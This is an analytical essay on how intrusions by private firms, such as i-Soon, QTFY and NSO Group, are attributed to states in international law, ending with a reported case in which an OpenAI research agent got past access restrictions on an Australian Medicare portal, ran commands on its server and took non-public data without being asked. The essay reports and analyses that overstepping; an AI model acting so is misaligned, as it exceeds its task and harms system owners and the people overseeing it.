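A frontier AI lab that retrieves its own weights resembles Google in Taiwan. It may hold government contracts and still have its own commercial reason for the intrusion. The analogy with the East India Company is limited, since the Company held a royal charter and kept its own soldiers, and no AI lab has either. Still, the Company's history shows that a state may blame people for a compatriot's act because they are within reach. In 1695 the English pirate Henry Every captured a treasure ship belonging to the Mughal emperor. The emperor's officials could not catch Every, so they locked up the Company's staff in Surat, who were English but had nothing to do with the raid.

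### Does using a proxy protect the sponsor?

Governments are supposed to like proxies because they can deny what a proxy did. Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, uses a mathematical model of delegation to argue that this advantage is smaller than it looks. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A state uses outside hackers to avoid the consequences of an attack.
2. Hackers who are unskilled, or who dislike the government's aims, need money, tools, threats or instructions before they are useful.
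3. The more a state does for them, the more evidence it creates and the closer it comes to legal responsibility.
4. A difficult target requires so much help that the state might as well attack it directly.
5. Delegation therefore pays mainly when the hackers are already both skilled and sympathetic, so that the state need only refrain from prosecuting or extraditing them.

Canfil adds that victims readily blame suspected sponsors without meeting the legal burden of proof, which he thinks they can rarely meet. Victims can also retaliate with sanctions or hacking. A sponsor that stays below the legal threshold may therefore still face many of the consequences it hoped to avoid.

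In the third step, Canfil describes a state's responsibility as growing with its support, but under Article 8 a state becomes fully responsible once its involvement crosses a threshold. More support gradually raises the risk of crossing that threshold and of leaving proof. In the model, states that have money or ideological appeal but few hackers of their own are an exception, and may still hire mercenaries.

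Canfil hoped that his conditions would help investigators rule out innocent states, but they give mixed results in the base case. An American AI lab is highly skilled and shares its government's interest in stopping model theft, so Washington would only need to let it act, and a suspicious analyst would consider the United States a leading suspect. But the United States also has some of the best government hackers in the world and gains little by leaving the work to a company. Canfil distinguishes "plausible" from "truthful" deniability. The American denial in the base case is truthful, but other states can't rely on it because a lying government would say the same thing.

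Survey experiments show more directly whether people blame the sponsor. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Each cadet read about an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The experiment randomly varied whether it was a cyberattack or an armed attack, and whether it came from the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. The cadets then chose one response from a list ranging from doing nothing to an armed attack on a state.

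In Sukin and Hedgecock's study of cadets, 27% chose an armed attack on Iran when the Iranian army was the attacker, compared with 7% when the attackers were insurgents sponsored by Iran. After controlling for the cadets' backgrounds and opinions, the study found that using a sponsored group lowered support for any military retaliation against a state, armed or cyber, by about 32 percentage points. Yet 71% of the cadets who read about the sponsored insurgents thought the group had strong ties to Iran. A few cadets worried about proof, but more said they wanted to deter another attack without starting a larger war.

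Sukin and Hedgecock also report that proxies made escalation more likely, with 27.5% of cadets escalating against insurgents and 13.5% against the Iranian army. This result deserves less weight. They counted a strike on the sponsor as an escalation if a proxy had attacked, so cadets responding to the Iranian army had fewer ways to escalate. They also compared their results with the rates expected if cadets had chosen at random. Cadets escalated more often than expected after a cyberattack by sponsored insurgents (54% compared with 43%), but less often after an armed attack by the same group (9% compared with 29%).

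Other experiments suggest that the protection is partial. In *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?*, Williamson (2024) used three surveys to test how Americans reacted to hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. According to Sukin and Hedgecock's summary, respondents blamed the sponsoring state less, but they wanted forceful retaliation against the proxy no less than against the sponsor. Costantino Pischedda and Andrew Cheon studied unclaimed attacks in a May 2022 experiment with 854 US residents. They argue in *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2023) that victims may be angry enough to blame someone confidently on little evidence. They have also found that, when the culprit is obvious, the appetite for escalation does not differ significantly between attacks it admits and attacks it denies.

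These results are compatible because a bare denial does little when everyone can see who did it, while a proxy gives the victim someone else to retaliate against. Anger also affects some audiences more than others. *Can you have it both ways?*, a study of a hypothetical terrorist attack, proposes that anger makes targets certain about who was responsible, while third parties with the same information stay doubtful. A victim state might therefore convince its own voters that Washington was behind the lab's break-in but fail to persuade its allies.

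Voters at home may be less forgiving of outsourcing. *Can Hierarchy Dodge Bullets?* (Johnson 2019), a survey experiment on military contractors, concluded that the public would hold politicians accountable for contractors' work directly or indirectly. Sukin and Hedgecock cite research by Yehonatan Abramson and Gil Baram, who found that governments responded to cyberattacks in face-saving, de-escalatory ways despite being highly confident about who attacked them.

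This evidence fits the base case only loosely. Williamson, Sukin and Hedgecock, and Pischedda and Cheon's 2022 survey all questioned Americans, and the attackers in the proxy experiments were hostile states or armed groups. An Indian or French official who finds an American AI company inside a government server may reason quite differently. If he does reason like the cadets, the lab has more to fear than the US government does, because it is an easier target.

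### Blame and responsibility come apart

Analysts often use political labels that cover far more operations than legal attribution does. For example, interface's *Cyber red flags* counts an operation as "state-backed" if it is "state-encouraged" or higher on Healey's spectrum. That threshold is at least two steps below the point where legal attribution becomes likely. By that standard, a newspaper could accurately call a break-in by a lab state-backed because cabinet members had encouraged it beforehand, even if the foreign ministry's lawyers advised that it was not an act of the United States. Readers would probably not notice the difference. Even in the base case, where no such label applies, a victim state may blame Washington because the lab is American and Washington is pleased with the result.

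A state can also be legally responsible for an intrusion that no other government publicly blames on it. Suppose the United States secretly approves a company's operation, and the company goes beyond what was approved and wipes a hospital server in an allied country. Under Article 7 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the wipe is probably an American act, and the United States would owe compensation. But the ally's investigators may find only the traces of an unknown private hacker and open an ordinary criminal case. If they do discover the approval, their government may prefer to settle the matter quietly with the United States.

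## How governments link a foreign company to its state

In the base case, the facts are given, including that nobody in Washington knew about the intrusion. A real victim state would start with server logs, perhaps the names of two engineers, and a suspicion about who else was involved. It would then have to decide how much it could prove and how much of that to make public.

### What counts as proof

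International law has no general code of evidence, and the International Law Commission left the subject out of the Articles on State Responsibility. Chen and colleagues explain that a state generally has to support its accusations. Some writers would reverse the burden for cyber operations, so that the state where an intrusion began would have to prove that it wasn't responsible. They argue that this state can inspect the machines and question the people involved, while the victim can't. Existing law doesn't support the reversal. In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed that signs that an operation came from a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. In the base case, a reversed burden would require the US government to prove that none of its officials had ever discussed the server with the lab. This is true, but the government could hardly prove it.

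Scholars usually describe four levels of proof. Prima facie evidence, the lowest, establishes a fact only if nobody rebuts it. A preponderance of evidence means the evidence for a claim outweighs the evidence against it. Clear and convincing evidence makes the claim highly probable, and proof beyond reasonable doubt rules out any rational alternative. The International Court of Justice came close to the highest level in the Bosnian Genocide case, where it required "fully conclusive" evidence because the charges were so grave.

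The prevailing view is that a state needs stronger evidence linking a hack to a foreign government the more severely it plans to respond. A state hacked by an American company could therefore summon the US ambassador on fairly weak evidence, but it should have much stronger evidence before it disrupts a US government network.

In the report they wrote with Chen, Chinese and European lawyers disagree about how much proof a government needs outside a courtroom. The Europeans think international law sets no particular standard, so a government decides for itself and bears the risk of being wrong. The Chinese lawyers think it must reach some minimum level of proof before it takes countermeasures, though they admit that nobody has defined the level. The Czech government refers to "a sufficient degree of certainty", which leaves the level largely open, and the Estonian government wants reasonable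 rather than absolute certainty. The disagreement would matter most if a government took countermeasures based on a guess that turned out to be right. Those countermeasures would be lawful on the European lawyers' view but might not be on the Chinese lawyers' view.

Proof that a company acted for a government is nearly always indirect. Forensic traces may lead investigators to an office, the office to an employee, and the employee's messages to a customer, and each of these inferences could be wrong. AI tools can sort through large amounts of this evidence, but investigators still have to justify each inference, which is harder if nobody can explain how the tool reached its result.

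The best evidence may also be illegal to collect. In the Corfu Channel case, the British navy swept the minefield in Albanian waters without permission. The Court condemned the sweep but relied on what the navy found. A victim state might be tempted to hack the lab to find out whether it had orders from its government. The Chinese lawyers would not let the victim state base a public accusation on evidence obtained this way, while the Europeans would allow it but hold that state separately responsible for the hack.

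### Accusing without showing the evidence

None of the governments that have published legal positions on cyberspace accepts a legal duty to disclose its evidence before accusing another state. Russia's comes closest, saying that states should not publicly blame one another without technical evidence. Germany's government thinks that explaining an accusation can make it more legitimate, but considers the explanation optional.

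The UN experts wrote in 2015 that accusations of organising and implementing wrongful acts "should be substantiated". This expectation is voluntary and ambiguous. A government could substantiate an accusation by having good evidence that it keeps secret, by showing the evidence privately to the accused, or by publishing it. Governments that keep their sources secret prefer the first reading. The Chinese lawyers warn that unpublished evidence makes mistakes more likely, but they accept that a false accusation may not be a legal wrong if no countermeasures follow it.

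Outsiders often have only the wording of an accusation to go on. Officials use phrases such as "highly likely" and "almost certain" to indicate roughly how confident they are. Words such as "directed", "sponsored", "linked" and "aware" are supposed to describe what the foreign government did, but officials use them much more loosely than lawyers would.

### i-Soon's orders and its stock

One of the most detailed public accounts of a company hacking for a government concerns i-Soon, a Chinese firm founded in Shanghai in about 2010. In March 2025, prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against eight of its staff and two police officers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, the firm's main customers were the Ministry of State Security, which handles foreign intelligence, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. It worked with at least 43 of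 their bureaus in at least 31 provinces and municipalities, and charged the equivalent of roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, plus more to analyse the contents. The defendants were at large when prosecutors announced the charges, so these claims remain allegations.

i-Soon's main customers all belonged to the Chinese state, but the bureaus sometimes operated independently of one another, and the company courted them separately. Its executives expected revenue of about $75 million by 2025. i-Soon therefore looks like a supplier with a large market, and it would be hard to call it an organ of the state under the test of complete dependence. A lawyer would have to assess each intrusion separately, and the intrusions differ considerably.

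Officials plainly ordered some of the intrusions. In December 2016, prosecutors say, Chengdu police officer Wang Liyu directed i-Soon to attack the website of a New York newspaper that opposes the Chinese Communist Party, and the firm flooded the site with traffic until it went down. The following May, Wang gave i-Soon the login for the site's administrator account. In September, another officer, Sheng Jing, wanted to know who in China had been reading the paper, and i-Soon sold the police a spreadsheet of internet addresses. If the prosecutors can prove these facts, the attack on the website was an act of China under Article 8, because i-Soon carried it out at an official's request.

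In another case, in 2018, Chinese police officers themselves used a tool they had bought from i-Soon to get into the Gmail-based account of an employee at a second New York newspaper. Police officers are state organs, so attributing the intrusion to China wouldn't depend on i-Soon's relationship with the ministry.

i-Soon also stole first and looked for a buyer afterwards. Its employees had broken into the mail server of a large American religious organisation before 2022. They did so again in 2022 and 2023, gaining access to about 200 email addresses. Members of the conspiracy then offered the inboxes to the two ministries, and the offer produced "further interest and direction" from at least one of them. Unless earlier evidence of an order turns up, the original break-in was i-Soon's own act. Buying the stolen mail wouldn't change that, since a state doesn't adopt an intrusion merely by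 benefiting from it. But once an official told the firm what to get next, i-Soon was acting on instructions in whatever it did to carry out the request.

Paying i-Soon for stolen mail gave it an incentive to steal, but that is different from directing it to enter a particular server. China's ministries paid well and i-Soon knew roughly what they would buy, so officials often had no need to ask, and such incentives can lead to the same thefts as orders would. Treating the two differently may therefore seem too generous to China, but the International Court of Justice refused to treat even regular payments to the contras as proof that Washington planned their offensives. Due diligence fits these facts better, because a ministry that buys stolen inboxes can hardly claim that it didn't know somebody was stealing them.

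The case against the Chinese state is weakest for the attempted intrusion into the US Commerce Department in May 2018. Liang Guodong, one of the defendants, sent deceptive emails to about 63 accounts there, without success. The indictment says he had already left i-Soon by then, and its account of the attempt doesn't mention any official who asked for it.

Prosecutors dropped most of these distinctions in public statements. The heading of the U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* describes i-Soon as hacking "at the Direction of the Chinese Government", and the release lists the Commerce Department among i-Soon's victims. Only well into the text does it mention that i-Soon sometimes acted on its own initiative. The department's national announcement, *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and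 Law Enforcement Officers*, also covers members of another hacking group and is more careful. It calls the company "ostensibly private" and mentions both the officials' direction and the hackers' own initiative near the top.

The prosecutors did not have to define the company's link to the state precisely, because their case didn't depend on that link. They charged conspiracy to commit computer intrusions and wire fraud, which are crimes under American law regardless of who the customer is. They called the hacking "state-sponsored", but the announcement did not accuse China of breaching international law. For a victim state preparing its own complaint against Washington, the indictment offers excellent examples of evidence, but it contains no finding that a company's intrusions as a whole were attributable to its state.

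### The companies behind Flax Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Flax Typhoon and Salt Typhoon are security researchers' names for two groups of Chinese hackers. The public knew these names for some time before learning which companies were involved.

In September 2024 the FBI took over a botnet of more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other consumer devices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China* attributes its use to "state-sponsored hackers". Biometric Update reports that the hackers worked for Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company that controlled the botnet, according to the FBI's affidavit. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said the company's chairman had publicly admitted gathering intelligence for Chinese security agencies. Such an admission is strong evidence of a relationship with the state,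 but it can't show who chose any particular target.

In August 2025, American agencies and their foreign partners published an advisory on Salt Typhoon, a campaign that broke into telephone companies around the world. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Cautions Companies on China-Sponsored Threats* (2025) reported that the campaign focused on the backbone routers of major telecoms providers. The agencies named three Chinese companies as suppliers of cyber products and services to China's military and its Ministry of State Security: Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology. The published link is mostly commercial. A company that supplies an intelligence service may be following its orders, or may be selling it a product without learning how the service uses it.

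The US Treasury sanctioned Integrity Technology Group and then Sichuan Juxinhe in January 2025. Britain sanctioned i-Soon and Integrity Technology Group in December 2025, and the EU listed both in March 2026. These sanctions target the companies and, as Germany's position on the EU list shows, need not involve any legal finding against China. So a long list of sanctioned Chinese firms is weak evidence that Western governments legally attribute the firms' intrusions to China.

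The newest case is the most useful for comparison because American agencies published unusually specific facts about the company. On 26 August 2026, they exposed a group known as QTFY and seized three of its internet domains. *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the FBI and the Justice Department called the group "state-sponsored". It describes the firm behind the group, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, as a front company funded by the Chinese government. An engineer whose firm helped with the operation told Kapko that investigators are finding such private companies more often, sometimes only after the companies have been in business for several years.

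The technical advisory issued the same day uses milder words. In FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the group is "China-linked" and the firm is an "enabling company". (CNMF is the Cyber National Mission Force, a part of US Cyber Command.) The agencies support these descriptions with several kinds of fact:

- **Customers:** the firm had business relationships with units of the Ministry of State Security. One of them, Unit 9086, had signed two contracts with i-Soon in 2019, and another had dealt with Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie, one of the Salt Typhoon companies.
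- **Staff:** some QTFY members had served in the Chinese military and used their old contacts to get contracts for work against critical infrastructure.
- **Users:** identifying marks in web traffic indicated that government personnel in Jiangsu, Qingdao, Jilin and Sichuan used the firm's network for hiding where an attack came from.
- **Targets:** the group used an exploit against the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve and NASA in 2019, and against three Energy Department laboratories in 2024.

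The evidence about users is probably the most valuable, because it places officials on the network. But if employees used the same network, an intrusion that came through it could have been the work of either group. "Enabling company" also looks like a more accurate description of QTFY than "front", since a front would exist only to carry out the state's work and QTFY seems to have had a business of its own. According to the advisory, its members bought and sold hacking tools and access to victims' networks on a freelance market. They also scanned a children's hospital and attacked a large retailer, neither of which is an obvious intelligence target.

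In *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, the commentator Tom Uren (2026) expects China's government to keep using these networks because they are too useful to give up. Usefulness is a reason to suspect a government, though the contras were also useful to the United States.

### What "awareness" adds

Two weeks after the QTFY announcement, American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), dated September and issued by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that the companies drew billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process,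 from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid who was sending the requests and from where.

The agencies wrote that the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than any the Justice Department made about i-Soon. "Likely" means the agencies may be wrong, and "awareness" means only that officials knew. In their summary, the agencies don't claim that any official ordered the distillation, paid for it or chose which models to copy. They also don't explain how they know what Beijing knew.

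Even if China knew what the companies were doing, that alone wouldn't make their conduct an act of China. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that tolerating, sheltering or even funding hackers isn't enough under Article 8. On Healey's spectrum, the accusation would amount at most to "state-ignored".

The United States could instead use China's awareness to argue that China failed in due diligence, since knowledge is one of the elements the United States would have to prove. Under the 2021 US statement, the duty applies once a state has been notified, and China could not claim after 8 September that it had not been told. A diplomatic note would have been better notice than an advisory written for American companies. The United States would still have trouble proving the other elements. The advisory accuses the companies of unauthorised access and of breaking American companies' terms of use.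 If Chinese officials had opened the accounts and asked the same questions themselves, they would also have broken those terms, but it isn't obvious which obligation to the United States they would have breached.

The involvement of military researchers could change the analysis. Rozen and Vicens, writing for Reuters, cite an earlier report by the agency that Chinese military researchers had used the outputs of leading American models to train Chinese systems. Military researchers are part of the state, so what they do in that role is China's conduct even if their superiors didn't know about it. That would settle attribution only for their work, and would leave open which obligation they breached.

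The agencies could have used stronger words but chose not to. They may have had no evidence of direction, or they may have had some and wanted to protect its source. Diplomacy may also have played a part, since President Xi was due in the United States later that month. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House had made a broader accusation in an April memo, shortly before President Trump's trip to Beijing. PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'* reported that the memo blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China", and that the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander". By September, the American government had gone from blaming unnamed entities to naming six companies and assessing what Beijing probably knew or intended.

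China responded the next day. Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry as urging the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". Mao Ning, a ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress in AI to its own technological strength and called for more cooperation. In these remarks she rejected the accusation as a whole and did not separately discuss whether her government had known. The United States had published no evidence on that point, which made such a denial easy.

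The advisory also contains an error in its dates that Beijing could use to challenge it. The agencies state that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a list of American models that includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, so the dates can't all be right. This may only be a slip in a long list, and it doesn't disprove the general accusation, which both companies had made themselves earlier in 2026. But other governments could use it to cast doubt on the claims they can't check, including the one about awareness.

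### Russia and the problem of mixed relationships

Accusations that the state tolerates hackers go back further in Russia's case. In a Chatham House study of the war in Ukraine, focused on 2022 to 2024, Hakmeh and colleagues found that Russian intelligence services commissioned some groups but left them some freedom in how they worked. Conti, a ransomware gang, and Killnet, a group of politically motivated hackers, fell into a broad middle category in which some groups had tacit approval and others acted entirely on their own. Commercial firms rented out servers, anonymity services and custom software, either for money or because they sympathised with Russia.

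The commercial firms most resemble a company like i-Soon, but their link to the state can be even harder to determine. A hosting provider that ignores complaints may rent one server to a military hacker and another to an ordinary thief. Evidence that Russian intelligence used the provider would not show that it controlled the provider or had any connection to the thief.

Hakmeh and colleagues conclude that Russia often escapes legal responsibility because the thresholds for attribution are high. Ukraine's allies have mostly avoided this problem by charging individuals, imposing sanctions and seizing infrastructure. These measures have had successes, such as an operation against the LockBit ransomware group, but many groups have come back under new names. A victim state can therefore act against a company without proving anything about the company's government, but it may have to act against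 the same people again a year later.

### NSO Group, a company without a state to blame

In 2021 France asked Israel for explanations about suspected spying with an Israeli company's software, but it did not publicly call the spying an Israeli act. The company, NSO Group, makes Pegasus, which secretly takes over a phone, and sells it to government agencies. Israel's Defence Ministry has to license the exports, but the customers choose whom to spy on. A group of news organisations had reported that President Macron's number was on a leaked list of possible targets. Press reports suggested that Morocco was responsible, which Morocco denied. Macron raised the matter with Israel's prime minister, and Israel's defence minister discussed NSO with his French counterpart in Paris.

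That November the US Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist for supplying spyware to governments that used it against officials, journalists and activists. The State Department said it was not taking action against the countries where the blacklisted companies were based.

When WhatsApp sued NSO in California over attacks on about 1,400 users, NSO argued that it was immune because it had acted for foreign governments. American courts rejected the argument. In 2022 the US government told the Supreme Court that no foreign state had supported NSO's claim. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in 2025, but the judge later reduced the award to a small fraction of that.

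The law mostly supports attributing Pegasus intrusions to NSO's customers rather than to Israel. When a foreign police force uses the spyware, the intrusion is an act of that force's state, just as the Chinese police's use of i-Soon's Gmail tool was an act of China. Israel's licence allows NSO to sell the software but doesn't instruct anyone to hack a particular phone. It also doesn't give NSO governmental powers, since selling software to governments is ordinary commerce. Israel could still be responsible under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility if it knowingly helped another state commit an international wrong. The accuser would have to show that Israeli officials knew how the customer would use the software.

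An official in Beijing might reasonably complain about the comparison. Israel formally approved NSO's exports, which is more involvement than American agencies alleged the Chinese government had in the distillation case. Yet the United States emphasized the Chinese government's awareness and took care not to blame the Israeli government. The difference between i-Soon and NSO can be explained by who their customers were, since i-Soon worked for its own government and NSO worked for foreign governments. That explanation doesn't work for the distillation companies, which apparently acted for themselves. Israel's alliance with the United States probably explains much of the remaining difference.

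Incident databases reflect these choices. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), which a group of research institutes set up, separates attacks by states, attacks by non-state groups with suggested links to a state, and attacks by other groups or individuals. Its coders depend largely on public reports and accusations. They would presumably put both the attack that Wang ordered and i-Soon's theft of mail on speculation in the second category, although only the first looks like an act of China. A count of "state-linked" incidents therefore measures how often somebody suggested a link, and is weak evidence of how often a state was legally responsible.

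### The same evidence against an American lab

Investigators in these cases repeatedly look at four kinds of evidence: a company's contracts, its personnel, its targets and its government's tolerance. In the base case, a victim state would look for all four and would infer a stronger link to the government than the facts justify.

If the lab supplied the US Defense Department with a chatbot, the contract would show that the two do business, but not that the government was involved in a break-in to a server abroad. Many foreign officials would still treat the contract as sufficient evidence. i-Soon's contracts mattered because the company sold hacking services. The victim state would need to know what the lab's contract covers, and classified terms would make that difficult. A contract for offensive cyber work would support a stronger inference, but the state would still need evidence linking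 it to this particular break-in.

The lab's security team may well include former intelligence officers, as QTFY included former soldiers. This is weak evidence by itself, since people with those skills often leave government for better pay. QTFY's military background mattered more because the American agencies reported that its members used their contacts to win hacking contracts. Evidence that one of the lab's engineers had called a former colleague at the National Security Agency on the morning of the break-in would be much stronger than the engineer's work history.

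The target should be the lab's strongest evidence that it acted on its own. i-Soon attacked dissidents, churches and foreign ministries, whose mail was worth little to a technology company unless a government wanted to buy it. The lab deleted property that had been stolen from it, which gave it an obvious private motive. But US agencies weakened this defence in the distillation advisory, which described the copying of American models as a threat to US technological leadership and called for a coordinated response by government and industry. A foreign official could reply that the lab and Washington now have the same interest, and that the deletion served both. Shared interests don't establish attribution, but the lab can no longer cite the target as proof that only a company had a motive.

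Tolerance is the only kind of evidence that the US government can still change after the break-in. At first it has tolerated nothing, because it doesn't know about the break-in. The victim state could still announce that the lab had acted "likely with US government awareness", and Washington could not easily disprove it. Once the victim state sends its evidence and asks for help, the American response becomes evidence too. If prosecutors open a case against the engineers, it becomes much harder to believe that Washington approved of the break-in. If they decline and give no reason, the victim state still can't treat the deletion as an American act, but it can point out that the United States made the same complaint about China.

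## When an AI lab's agent breaks into a foreign system

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on computers with little or no human direction at each step. Unlike the engineers in the base case, who meant to break in, an agent can break in without anyone intending it. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent did this to an Australian government website. It is probably the best-documented case of a frontier lab's agent entering a foreign government's system, and Australia's government had to decide in public whom to blame.

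### The Medicare intrusion

On 23 November Katy Gallagher, Australia's minister for government services, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened.

OpenAI staff asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then got past the restrictions on a portal with statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data.

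OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing what the company called billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. The team wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The team had found no sign that the model had seen patient records or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in.

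Almost 36 hours passed before Services Australia's staff noticed the email in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Gallagher said the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion two days later.

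Some security researchers doubted that the agent had hacked anything. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that, in archived copies, the portal's code sent visitors to an entrance that required no password. The files that appeared on the server may have been only charts that the portal generated for anyone who requested them. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

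OpenAI's own email makes that doubt harder to sustain. The company said the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, which goes beyond reading a public page. Even if the portal let every visitor in as a guest, it may not have permitted them to do that. But neither side had released the agent's logs when the doubts appeared, so outsiders had to rely largely on the company's description.

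### How Canberra classified it

Albanese blamed OpenAI. At a press conference in New York, he said he had told its chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He objected to the delay and to the use of a public mailbox. Before a journalist asked whether a state actor was behind the intrusion, he had already said it began with OpenAI's researchers looking into spending on medicines. In Canberra, his deputy, Richard Marles, said the agent had climbed a fence that wasn't very high and "wasn't asked to" do so.

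The government treated the intrusion as a possible crime and a gap in regulation. Albanese set up a taskforce led by his own department that included the country's signals intelligence agency and AI Safety Institute. He referred the matter to a parliamentary committee on AI and asked for urgent advice on whether to involve the federal police. Five days later, the government still intended to pursue criminal charges if possible but had not determined who was legally responsible, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The company had apologised by then, and Albanese called it "constructive and open". No police referral appears to have been made public since.

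The government named the review without blaming anyone. The *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C) calls the intrusion an "AI-driven cyber incident". On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but kept the review's findings secret. One recommendation is to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour and agents' cyber incidents within a fixed time. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) adds that the government is weighing options for a "failure to prevent" offence. None of this binds OpenAI yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. Dedicated AI safety legislation is due in 2027.

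A failure-to-prevent offence would suit an intrusion like this one, because hacking laws generally require that a person intended to gain access, and here perhaps no one did. The new offence would punish companies for intrusions they failed to stop, roughly as due diligence holds states responsible for such failures.

Albanese's opening statement in New York did not mention the US government, and there appears to be no public report that Canberra raised the intrusion with Washington. That silence does not establish Australia's legal position, because government lawyers may have considered American responsibility and rejected it, or nobody may have asked them. AAP News' *'Wait and see'* reported the same week that President Trump had rejected calls for countries to rein in AI together, while Albanese intended to keep pressing for guardrails. Albanese may also have wanted to avoid a second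 argument with Washington.

China's state news agency also didn't mention the US government, though it had more reason to. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) attributes the intrusion to OpenAI and quotes Marles calling its impact "relatively minor". One short news item is weak evidence of what officials in Beijing thought, but it shows that attributing the intrusion to the US government was not inevitable.

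### Would the law have reached the United States?

On the known facts, the law supports Canberra's classification. OpenAI is not an organ of the American state, and looking up medical spending is not governmental work that American law had empowered it to do. The presidential programme for private hacking didn't exist until August. No American official is known to have asked for the research or the intrusion, and none has since adopted the intrusion as the state's own act. Due diligence wouldn't help Australia much, because there is no sign that American officials knew about the intrusion in June, and the harm was small.

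The timing also protects the United States on that last point, because OpenAI did not publicly disclose until July, a month after the Medicare intrusion, that its agents had broken into another company's systems. After that disclosure, Washington would find it harder to plead ignorance if an OpenAI agent got into a foreign ministry next year. Further warning came from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, which found public records of agents probing the Australian health institute and two American data sites in May and June. It linked them to groups of agents that others had traced to OpenAI. OpenAI replied that much of this overlapped with cases it was already reviewing.

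An act that no human chose still fits badly into the rules on attribution. Article 8, on acts that a state instructs, directs or controls, covers the conduct of a "person or group of persons", and an AI agent is neither. The simplest solution is to treat the agent as equipment. The company is then the "person", and whatever its agent does is the company's conduct, much as a builder is responsible for damage by a runaway crane. This links the agent's conduct to OpenAI but doesn't link OpenAI to the US government, and nothing else in the Medicare case does.

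So the question of whether anybody can "instruct" an unintended act doesn't arise until a government sets the task.

### If a government had set the task

Suppose first that the US health department runs the agent itself, to compare drug prices abroad, and the agent breaks into the Australian portal. The department is an organ of the state, so the break-in is an American act even though no official involved wanted it. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, reach the same conclusion about an autonomous system that a military cyber command deploys. They argue that Article 4, on state organs, settles attribution whether a person or a machine carried out the operation. They add that applying Article 8 to a state's own organ would only make the accuser's case harder to prove.

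Their example is a weapon, whose users at least expect it to attack something, whereas the health department expected a table of prices. But Article 4 does not depend on how aggressive the organ's plans were. The official act is running the agent on the open internet, and the break-in is a result of that act. If the law let governments disown whatever their software did unasked, they could avoid responsibility by supervising it less. The department could plead force majeure, a defence for unforeseen events beyond a state's control, but it would probably fail because a state can't use that defence if its own conduct helped cause the event.

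The answer is different if the department hires OpenAI to collect the prices and OpenAI's agent breaks in. Article 8 then applies, and because the department's instruction was lawful, the break-in looks like OpenAI's own act.

A victim state could reply that the break-in was incidental to the job. A human contractor who hacks a server usually has a reason of his own, such as saving time or making money on the side. The agent was only trying to get the numbers the department had asked for, so its intrusion was closer to the task than most human excesses are. This is a good argument, but it seems too broad, because nearly anything an agent does in pursuit of a task could count as incidental to it. Governments would then bear a risk that the International Law Commission meant to leave with the contractor.

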